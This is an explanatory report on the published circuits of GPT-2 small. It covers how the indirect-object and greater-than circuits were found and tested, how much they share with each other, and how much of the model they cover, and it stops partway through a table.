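# How far the published circuits of GPT-2 small share components, and how much of the model they cover

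## GPT-2 small's parts and what a circuit study measures

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 language models that OpenAI built in 2019. Given text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. OpenAI published its weights, and it has since been a standard model to study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. From 2022 on, researchers in the field traced several of its behaviours to small sets of internal parts, which they call circuits. For example, one circuit ends a sentence with the right name, and another chooses a year later than one already mentioned.

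Researchers study one behaviour at a time because they can't yet explain the whole model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noted that researchers had explained everything a few small networks do on their training data, but that this was still intractable for language models. If every behaviour needed its own parts, a list of circuits would be no simpler than the model, and studying one circuit would tell us nothing about the next. So it matters whether circuits share parts, and how much of the model the known ones cover. Some sharing is certain, because GPT-2 small has 156 large parts and surely more than 156 behaviours. It is still unclear how much circuits share, and whether a shared part does the same job in each.

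### The model in numbers

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer of 3,072 neurons. In total, it has 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and 36,864 neurons. In this report, "component" means a head or a whole MLP layer. Head 9.1 is head 1 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, work through the parameter count matrix by matrix. Their per-layer figures, multiplied by 12, give these totals:

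| Part | Number | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 144 | 28,348,416 | 22.8% |
| MLP layers | 12 | 56,669,184 | 45.5% |
| Token and position embeddings | 50,257 tokens, 1,024 positions | 39,383,808 | 31.6% |
| Layer norms (rescaling steps) | 25 | 38,400 | 0.03% |
| Total | | 124,439,808 | |

The embeddings are lookup tables that hold a vector of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary and for each position in the text. The model reuses the token table at the output to turn vectors into scores for tokens. The *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator that gives the same total, therefore lists no parameters for the output step.

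How much of the model a circuit covers depends on the unit of measurement, because components differ greatly in size. One head has about 197,000 parameters, and one MLP layer has 4.7 million, as many as 24 heads. A circuit with a sixth of the heads and no MLP layers therefore contains under 4% of the model's parameters.

### How the parts work together

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of the transformer, GPT-2's type of network, that circuit studies rely on. At every token position, GPT-2 small keeps a vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream, which starts as the sum of the token's embedding and the position's embedding. Each component computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. The added information stays there unless a later component adds its negative.

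After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by the token table, which yields one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as one term per head, one per MLP layer and one for the original embedding. Researchers can therefore read off each component's direct contribution to the prediction. To measure what a component contributes indirectly, by changing the input of a later one, they have to intervene in the model.

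An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Its output at position *i* is

output(i) = Σ A(i,j) · x(j) · W_OV, summed over all positions j up to and including i,

where x(j) is the residual stream at position *j*. The weights A(i,j) are positive and sum to one, and they determine where the head "attends". To get them, the head computes a query vector at position *i* and a key vector at each position *j*; the better the two match, the larger the weight. W_OV is a fixed matrix that determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. The two halves are independent, so a pair of heads can attend to the same name and write opposite things about it. And an earlier head can influence a later one by three routes: through the later head's queries, its keys or its values (the vectors that it copies).

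An MLP layer works at each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds its own output vector to the stream, scaled by the result. Only heads carry information from one token to another, so a study of a task such as name copying has good reason to begin with them, and MLP layers have been explored less as a result. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, excluding embeddings, and that studying heads alone can explain less than the remaining third, because many heads interact with MLP layers.

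### Induction heads and previous-token heads

Several of the published circuits contain the same combination of heads. The text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which GPT-2 small should continue with "ley", illustrates this combination. For simplicity, the example treats "Durs" and "ley" as single tokens.

A previous-token head attends, at every position, to the token just before. At the first "ley", it therefore writes information about "Durs" into the stream. Later, at the second "Durs", an induction head forms a query for positions preceded by "Durs". The key at "ley" matches because the previous-token head put that information there. The induction head attends to "ley" and copies it, which raises the logit of "ley" as the next token. In general, the pair continues the pattern A B … A with B. The induction head uses the previous-token head's output, so the mechanism requires at least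 two layers. Elhage and colleagues found it in a two-layer model with no MLPs.

The standard test uses random tokens, so the ordinary statistics of language don't help the model predict them. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, each sequence repeated once, and measured where every head attended. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, and among the 20 that contributed most to the correct prediction. A head named for its behaviour on random tokens may behave differently in an English sentence.

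### From a prompt to a circuit

Conmy and colleagues found that the circuit studies published up to 2023 shared a workflow. Researchers first pick a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric. They then decide how finely to divide the model, and remove parts until only the necessary ones remain.

The prompts come from a template. Wang and colleagues studied how the model identifies the indirect object of a sentence. They used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", and varied the names, places and objects. Each prompt has a contrast prompt that has the same grammar but lacks the clue. In the contrast prompts for this task, three unrelated names replace the original two, so no name repeats and no answer stands out.

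Their metric is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one ("Mary" minus "John"). A difference of *d* means the right answer is e^d times as probable as the wrong one, so a difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. The metric is deliberately narrow, so a head that raised every name's logit equally would not change it, even if the model needed that head. The contrast prompts narrow the measurement further, because whatever both prompts need, such as the grammar, tends to drop out of the comparison. A published circuit therefore explains the difference between two kinds of prompt and can leave out much of what both depend on.

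To find out what matters, researchers replace a component's output and watch the metric, an operation known as ablation. They have three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and called zero an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues took the average over the contrast prompts. An average over the original prompts would have preserved the very fact that a name is repeated.
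- An interchange intervention substitutes the output that the component produces on one particular other prompt. Conmy and colleagues preferred it, citing an argument that zeros and averages both push the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

The choice of replacement values can decide what a study finds. Conmy and colleagues wrote an algorithm, ACDC, that tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. On two tiny transformers with known circuits, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when the replacement values were zeros, but did badly when they came from contrast inputs.

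Ablation measures a component's total effect, including its effects through later components. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the direct effect. To test whether head *h* acts directly on the output, they first run the model on the original prompt and on the contrast prompt and save all the outputs. Next they run the original again with *h* set to its contrast output and every other head frozen at its original output, and record the final residual stream. In a last run they insert that recorded stream and measure the change in logit difference. Because the other heads are frozen, the result excludes any effect *h* has through them. It still includes effects through MLP layers, so "direct" here means "through no other head". The same procedure works with a later head's queries, keys or values as the target, which lets researchers trace a circuit backwards from the output.

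The remaining parts form a candidate circuit, which researchers then test by itself. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria that later studies adopted. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's average logit difference when everything else is ablated.

- **Faithfulness**: the circuit alone performs about as well as the model, so F(C) is close to F(M).
- **Completeness**: circuit and model still perform alike after the same components, whichever they are, have been taken out of both.
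- **Minimality**: every component in the circuit makes a clear difference to performance, at least once certain others are gone.

The completeness criterion is needed because models contain redundant parts. If either of two separate sub-circuits can do the task alone, a study that finds only one of them will report perfect faithfulness. But if that one is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still does the task. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check in full, so Wang and colleagues sampled subsets and searched for bad cases. Incomplete checking is a serious weakness when comparing circuits, because a redundant part that is missing from one list and present in another will look like a difference between tasks.

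### Counting what two circuits share

Overlap is the number of components that two circuits share. If circuit P has 20 heads, circuit Q has 10, and 5 heads are in both, the overlap is a quarter of P and half of Q. The Jaccard index gives a single figure for the pair by dividing the number of shared components by the number that appear in either circuit, here 5 / (20 + 10 − 5) = 0.2. Its maximum depends on the circuits' relative sizes, so even if P contained all of Q, the index would be only 0.5.

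Some overlap arises by chance. Two random sets of *a* and *b* heads, drawn from 144, share ab/144 heads on average, which is 1.4 for P and Q. Random draws would share five or more heads about once in 200 tries, so an overlap of five looks like real structure.

That calculation assumes that all 144 heads are equally likely to be in a circuit, which may not be true. Heads that act directly on the output, for example, tend to be in the last few layers. If P and Q both lay entirely within the same four layers, the pool would be 48 heads, the expected overlap would be 4.2, and five shared heads would be unremarkable. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studies the heads that sycophancy and lying share in larger models. To account for this problem, it compares the overlaps with both a plain random draw and one that takes layers into account. Most circuit studies of GPT-2 small include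 neither baseline.

MLP layers inflate overlap far more easily than heads do, since there are only 12. Two circuits with eight MLP layers each must share at least four, and would share 5.3 on average if the layers were chosen at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in several newer models and found that MLP layers made up the great majority of the core that tasks shared. Heads and MLP layers therefore need separate counts. An MLP layer may also be missing from a circuit because nobody tested it. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running and searched only among heads.

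When an algorithm ranks the heads and keeps the top few, the cut-off adds another source of error. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared a dense model's top-ranked heads with those of a version with most of its weights removed, and found a Jaccard index of 0.67. But many heads had the same score, and almost all of the apparent agreement came from the order in which the software listed tied heads. Breaking the ties at random lowered the index to about 0.03.

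Even two circuits for the same task don't match perfectly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits from GPT-2 for variants of the indirect-object task and compared their most important connections. The average Jaccard index was between 0.30 and 0.57, depending on what differed between the prompts. If the circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.4, their connections would overlap about as much as those for some rewordings of a single task. Comparing connections is stricter than comparing heads, because two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently.

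## Indirect object identification: the 26-head circuit

GPT-2 small continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues published a circuit for it in 2022 that was, to their knowledge, the largest end-to-end account of a natural behaviour in a language model at the time. Researchers still use its list of heads as a reference. For example, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, compares the heads that six automatic methods find with this list.

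Wang and colleagues used 15 prompt templates, in which every name, place and object is one token long and either name can come first. A simple procedure solves every prompt: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues claim that the model's heads carry out these steps, with some detecting the repetition, others turning attention away from the repeated name, and others copying the name that is left.

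### How the heads pass the signal along

The signal starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Head 0.10 does the same, but its attention is more diffuse.

Induction heads supply the same information less directly. Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 record, at the "went" after the first "John", that the previous token was "John". Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 can then attend from the second "John" to "went", and heads 5.8 and 5.9 do so more weakly. On repeated random text, induction heads raise the logit of the token they attend to. In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the induction heads produce that pointer.

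The S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. At the final "to", they put about half of their attention on the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads wrote there. Their output enters the queries of the name movers, the heads that write the answer, and makes those heads attend less to "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced this input with its value on the contrast prompts, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

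This signal could identify the subject by its name or by its position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences, took the S-inhibition heads' outputs, and inserted them into the original run. With random names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they swapped the first two names, so that the position pointed to "Mary" but the repeated name was still "John", it fell to −0.99, and the model favoured "John". With both signals reversed, it fell to −3.16. A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried, with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference:

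logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and "name" is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the reversed one. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. The position signal is probably relative, such as the distance between the two Johns, because adding text at the start of the sentence left the logit difference unchanged.

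The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with ones from sentences with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads did. Replacing them with outputs for a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

At the final "to", name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy the name into the prediction. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

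Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the prediction, which would reduce the loss when the model is wrong. The remaining eight heads are backup name movers, which mainly matter when the regular name movers are removed.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Function | Circuit's logit difference without the class |
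|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Mark that "John" came just before | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Find the first "John" | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Point to the first "John" via "went" | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Turn the name movers away from "John" | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Copy "Mary" to the output | 2.11 |
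| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | 4.07 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Partly replace missing name movers | not tested alone |

The last column comes from Wang and colleagues' minimality tests. The intact circuit scored 2.62 in those tests but 3.10 in their main result, so the column is best used to compare classes of heads. The circuit can still do most of the task after losing all its regular name movers, but without the S-inhibition heads it barely favors one name over the other.

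### How well the circuit passes its tests

Over 100,000 prompts, the full model had an average logit difference of 3.56. With every other head ablated, the circuit reached 3.10, or 87% of the model's performance.

Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit with 13 heads: the regular name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. The other 13 published heads are therefore unnecessary for faithfulness, so faithfulness alone can't justify including them.

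The argument for including them is based on completeness, which is tested by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model and comparing the two. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit stayed close to the model, while the 13-head circuit did much worse than the model. They then ran a greedy search, which builds a set of heads by repeatedly adding the one with the largest effect from a random sample. It found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the logit differences of the 26-head circuit and the model, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The faithfulness figure is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. The smaller circuit had similarly large gaps under this search.

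After such a removal, the circuit and the model differ only in the heads outside the 26, so those heads must matter in the damaged model. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell what those outside heads do. The sets of heads that the search found, such as {2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6, 9.9}, mix several classes and don't suggest a single missing function.

The circuit passed the minimality test, but the margin varied widely between heads. Removing S-inhibition head 8.10 lowered the circuit's logit difference by 0.77 when the other S-inhibition heads had already been removed. Removing backup head 9.0 lowered it by 0.04, about 1% of the model's original logit difference, when all the name movers and negative heads had already been removed. Researchers who count the heads that two circuits share give 8.10 and 9.0 equal weight.

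### Backup heads and the limits of membership

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they ablated the three they had found and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching with those three heads ablated, other heads now had large direct effects on the output.

They kept the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, and they called this choice arbitrary. The eight don't all work the same way:

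- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like regular name movers.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both.
- Head 11.2 favours the subject.
- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

Part of the recovery comes from the negative name movers, which oppose the right answer less after the ablation. One of them, head 10.7, begins to support it. Wang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the model learned this redundancy because dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, favors it.

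Measurements on the intact model tend to miss the eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them together with the backups did 1.9 times the summed damage of the individual removals. The paper then ranked every other head by how much more its removal mattered once the name movers were gone. This ranking separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best ranking based on the intact model scored 0.67. When the paper instead began by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. The eight heads therefore compensate for these name movers specifically, rather than for damage in general.

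Researchers disagree about whether the backups are inactive until the ablation. Gong and colleagues call them dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened the signal from upstream heads in steps instead of deleting it. If a later head switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. For seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, the contribution rose roughly linearly as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the compensation is a fixed response already present in the intact model. The original results partly support this conclusion, since Wang and colleagues saw slight positive effects before the ablation from the heads that later took over.

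On either account, which heads belong to the circuit depends on the test. A search of the intact model would probably leave out the backups, while a search after ablating the name movers would probably include them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the GPT-2 small circuit as 18 heads in six groups, which is its size without the backups. If those are the 18 non-backup heads, the Jaccard index between the two versions of the circuit is only 18/26, or 0.69. A circuit for another task that includes head 10.1, a backup, would overlap with the longer list but might not with the shorter one.

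### What the circuit leaves out, and how large it is

The circuit contains only attention heads, but Wang and colleagues also briefly tested ablating the MLP layers. Ablating the first MLP layer alone reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model favoured the wrong name. Ablating any one of the other 11 had little effect, but ablating all 11 together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The behaviour therefore depends on MLP layers that the circuit leaves out. These experiments don't show whether those layers do something specific to the task or maintain representations that many tasks need.

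The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads and contain about 4% of its parameters. Wang and colleagues gave a smaller figure, 1.1%, because they counted pairs of a head and a token position, and included each head only at the position where it matters. A prompt of about 16 tokens has some 2,300 such pairs, and 26 of them make 1.1%. The same heads would make up a smaller percentage of the pairs in a longer prompt, so the 18% figure is the right one for judging how many of the model's heads remain for other tasks.

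In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, Wang and colleagues also found a small set of heads that write directly to the output, though not all of them attend to the two names.

### Prompts on which the described algorithm should fail

The three-step procedure works only if exactly one name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John hands something over. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject, the rate was 0.4%. Repetition affects the answer, as the circuit predicts. But GPT-2 small still preferred the right name on more than three quarters of the prompts, whereas a model that simply discarded repeated names would have had no name left to output.

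Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated why. They inserted "Mary was happy" into the prompts, and in a harder version also "Mary sat on a bench", so that the right name occurred two or three times. They measured the logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Occurrences of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
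|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | none added |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the new prompts, the original circuit outperformed the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation procedure. The 2022 circuit specifies which token positions feed each head, and only the second "John" feeds the duplicate-token and induction heads. Isolating the circuit therefore removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated. The S-inhibition heads receive only the information that "John" is repeated, so they suppress "John", the wrong answer, and not "Mary", the right one.

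The effect is clearest in head 8.6. In the full model it divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends mostly to "John". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 favour "John" even in the full model, which may explain why the model still usually gets the answer right.

To describe what the full model does, Nainani and colleagues restored some of the deleted connections. Restoring ten connections from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads brought the circuit to 77% of the model's logit difference. For the prompts with three occurrences, restoring 20 connections brought it to 79%. Both new versions keep the original circuit's 26 heads and 110 connections, which make up 92% and 85% of their connections. They found no new name movers with path patching, and the same S-inhibition heads had the largest effects.

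This is good evidence that the model uses the same main heads on prompts that the original description doesn't cover. The 100% figure for shared heads is weaker evidence, because the search started from the 26 heads and looked for additions. That method can find missing heads but is less likely to detect that one of the original heads has become unnecessary.

It is still unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model performs better when the right name comes first in the sentence. Nainani and colleagues suggested that the choice begins in previous-token head 2.2, which attends much more to whichever name comes first. Their evidence is mainly the head's attention pattern, and they left the mechanism to later work.

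### Why reported accuracies range from 57% to 99%

Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of prompts, but two later papers give much lower figures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) measured an accuracy of 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) found that the model prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts and concluded that it can't do the task.

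| Study | Prompts | What counts as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000, from 15 templates | Right name scores above the subject | 99.3% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 300, from 4 templates | First word generated is the right name | 79.7% |
| Xu | 500, from 1 template | Right name scores above the subject | 57% |
| Xu | the same 500 | Right name scores above every other token | 13% |

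The figures of about 80% and 99.3% are compatible because they measure different things. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model generate text and required its first word to match the right name. If the model wrote "the" or "his", they counted it as a failure, even if "Mary" scored far above "John". Such continuations are common. On the prompts of Wang and colleagues, the right name had an average probability of 49%.

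The model also failed far more often when the object was "the keys" (42 of 45 prompts, or 93.3%) than with the other seven objects (7.5%). One plausible reason is that "the keys to" often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the car". Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested a different explanation, that an internal feature for cryptographic keys interferes with the task, but accuracy on these prompts did not recover when they removed the feature. Overall accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 85.7% across five random samples of prompts.

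The 57% is harder to explain, since Xu compared the same two logits as Wang and colleagues. One possible cause is that GPT-2 small splits some of the names into several tokens, in which case the comparison may be between fragments of names. Xu designed the prompts for three larger models and chose words that are single tokens in those models' vocabularies. Xu's template is also printed with a space after the final "to". GPT-2's usual tokens for names inside a sentence already include the preceding space, so an extra one would make them unlikely. But Pythia 1B, one of the larger models, gave the right name the higher logit on 99.8% of these prompts, so an extra space could explain the 57% only if it affected GPT-2 small much more than Pythia.

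Neither cause is confirmed, but other measurements suggest that the problem lies in the set-up, not the model. Nainani and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.48 on their own standard prompts, close to the original 3.56 and equivalent to odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of the right name. Gong and colleagues measured an average of 2.57, or odds of about 13 to 1.

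## Greater-than: the year-comparison circuit

GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two-digit endings that are nearly all above 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traces this behaviour to seven attention heads and four MLP layers. The heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and the MLP layers raise the logits of later years. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Hanna and colleagues searched the MLP layers as well as the heads.

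### What counts as a right answer

Hanna and colleagues built their prompts from one template and 120 nouns for things that last, such as "war", "siege" and "friendship". They wrote the start year as XXYY, with a century XX between 11 and 17, and ended each prompt with the first two digits of the end year, also XX. GPT-2 splits most of these years into two tokens, so the model only has to supply the last two digits. But 1700 is a single token, so "17" followed by "00" doesn't occur as a year when ordinary text is tokenized. Hanna and colleagues therefore left out all single-token years.

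Each prompt has many right answers, so a logit difference between one right and one wrong answer would miss most of the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues used the probability difference instead:

probability difference = Σ p(y) over all y > YY − Σ p(y) over all y ≤ YY

Here p(y) is the probability of the two-digit ending y. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%, which is the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid years, not an accuracy. Because the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, valid years received between 82% and 91% of the probability on average, and invalid years at most 9%. The most probable continuation was valid for every prompt.

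A model that always answered "99" would also do well on this measure. To rule that out, Hanna and colleagues also calculated the cutoff sharpness, p(YY+1) − p(YY−1). It averaged 6.0%, so the probability jumps at the start year. The probability drops again 15 to 20 years later, probably because wars and dynasties in the training text rarely last longer than that.

### From the output back to the start year

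Hanna and colleagues used path patching with contrast prompts whose start year ends in 01. After "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17", nearly every ending is valid. A component that depends on the start year will therefore raise endings such as 15 when it receives this input, which lowers the probability difference for the original prompt.

MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the output. (The next section discusses head 9.1 as a successor head, which makes the next item in a sequence more likely.) Hanna and colleagues then traced the inputs to these components. MLP 11 depends mostly on the three MLP layers before it, MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9, and MLP 9 on MLP 8 and head 9.1. MLP 8 depends on six more heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. Information about the start year can reach these MLP layers only through heads, which attend to the YY token from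 the final position.

To see what each component writes, Hanna and colleagues multiplied its output by the token table, a technique called the logit lens. For the heads, the start year itself scored higher than any other token. The heads alone would therefore push the model towards "32", which is a wrong answer. The preference for later years appears only in the MLP layers:

| Layer | What its output does to the year logits | Performance lost without its direct effect | Performance lost without its effect through later MLPs |
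|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | Singles out the start year | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | Raises years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | Raises years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year | not given | none, as it is the last layer |

MLP 8 mainly prepares the input of the later layers, while MLP 10 mainly acts on the output.

Hanna and colleagues also traced the heads' inputs. At the YY position, the heads read values that come mostly from MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Adding these gives a full circuit of ten heads and eight of the model's 12 MLP layers.

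Even the full circuit doesn't explain why the heads attend to the start year. Hanna and colleagues did not study what influences the heads' queries, and they left the queries' inputs intact when they tested the full circuit. When Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the circuit for their study of automated discovery, they found that connections into these queries would have made up more than half of the total, so they compromised by including only those from early MLP layers. auto_circuit's *Greaterthan official*, a later software version of the circuit, limits these connections in a similar way. The number of connections in the circuit therefore depends partly on a programmer's choice, although the list of heads does not.

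### How well the circuit passes its tests

In the main test, the seven heads and MLPs 8 to 11 kept their original input along the circuit's connections, and the rest of the model received the 01 prompts. The probability difference was 72.7%, or 89% of the full model's 81.7%. The cutoff became slightly sharper, at 8%. The full circuit's probability difference was about the same, at 71.5%.

Hanna and colleagues then reversed the test, giving the circuit the 01 prompts and the rest of the model the original ones. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones. The circuit probably still raised the probability of years soon after 01, which for most prompts come before the true start year. The rest of the model received the true start year but could not correct the answer.

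These tests show that the circuit is mostly sufficient and that the model needs it. They don't check completeness, so the circuit could be missing parts that, like the backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit, matter only when others are disabled.

Two later studies support the circuit. On 100 of the original prompts, Conmy and colleagues' rebuilt version scored 72%, compared with 84% for the full model. In one run, their search algorithm ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and all 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. This agreement is reassuring, but the two searches were not fully independent because both used the same kind of contrast prompt.

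*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) checked the connections without replacing anything. Its method runs the model once and divides each component's input into contributions from earlier components. The paper tested four claims about the circuit, such as the claim that MLP 9 relies on head 9.1, on 100 prompts. It excluded layer 0, because components there contribute heavily to almost any prompt. For every claim, at least one of the sources Hanna and colleagues had named then ranked among the top four contributors.

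The six heads that feed MLP 8, however, differed widely in rank. Among about 60 possible sources, head 5.5 ranked 2nd, 7.10 ranked 7th, 6.9 ranked 10th and 8.8 ranked 31st. Chen and colleagues caution that contribution and causal effect can differ, so the low rank doesn't prove that head 8.8 is unnecessary, but it suggests that the heads on the list are not equally important.

### How the neurons of MLP 10 add up to a comparison

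Hanna and colleagues studied MLP 10 neuron by neuron because of its large direct effect. They replaced the direct contribution of each of its 3,072 neurons in turn and found that most had almost no effect on the task.

None of the important neurons computes greater-than alone, and the way an MLP layer works explains why. Ignoring the final rescaling, neuron *j* adds this amount to the logit of year *y*:

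contribution = a_j(YY) × w_j(y)

The activation a_j depends on the start year, but the weights w_j are fixed, and they determine which years the neuron raises or lowers. A different start year can therefore only make the same pattern stronger or weaker. For greater-than, the pattern itself has to change, because the step from low to high must come after the start year, whether that is 32 or 60.

A sum of several neurons can do this. Suppose one neuron activates when the start year passes 40 and raises all years after 40, and another does the same at 60. Their sum is a rough step function that shifts with the start year. The real neurons are less tidy. The fourth most important one raises late years whatever the start year is. The tenth lowers all years, but only when the start year is in about the last decade of the century, when few right answers remain. The third does nothing for start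 years between about 10 and 50 and has a distinct pattern for other start years.

Hanna and colleagues summed the contributions of the ten most important neurons and got an imperfect greater-than operation. Summing the top 100 or 200 made the step between YY and YY+1 clearer. Path patching the top ten showed the same pattern. These results describe what the ten neurons write to the output, but they don't show that the model could do the task with only those ten in the layer, so the ten are a sample of the mechanism and not a neuron-level circuit. Hanna and colleagues saw a similar division of labour in the other MLP layers but published the detailed study only for MLP 10.

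It is less clear how the neurons' activations come to depend on the start year in the right way. When Hanna and colleagues reduced the input of MLP 8 to two dimensions, the start years lay in order along a curve. The output of head 7.10 had the same structure, but the output of head 7.8, which is outside the circuit, did not. GPT-2's token embeddings already contain much of this order.

The interventions gave little evidence that the MLP layers use this apparent number line. Removing the two dimensions barely changed performance. When Hanna and colleagues erased all linearly recoverable information about the start year from the heads' output, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The MLP layers may use the year in a form that the erasure leaves intact. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the ordered structure may not fully explain the model's ability to compare years.

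### Prompts that use the same circuit, and prompts that don't

If the circuit compares numbers in general, it should also be active on other prompts that call for a larger number. Hanna and colleagues tried several, and tested how much of the model's performance remained when they ablated every connection outside the original circuit:

| Prompt, with an example start year | Suitable answer | What GPT-2 small does | Does the circuit account for it? |
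|---|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | above 32 | Answers above 32 | Yes, 98.8% recovered |
| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" | above 32 | Answers above 32 | Mostly, 88.9% recovered |
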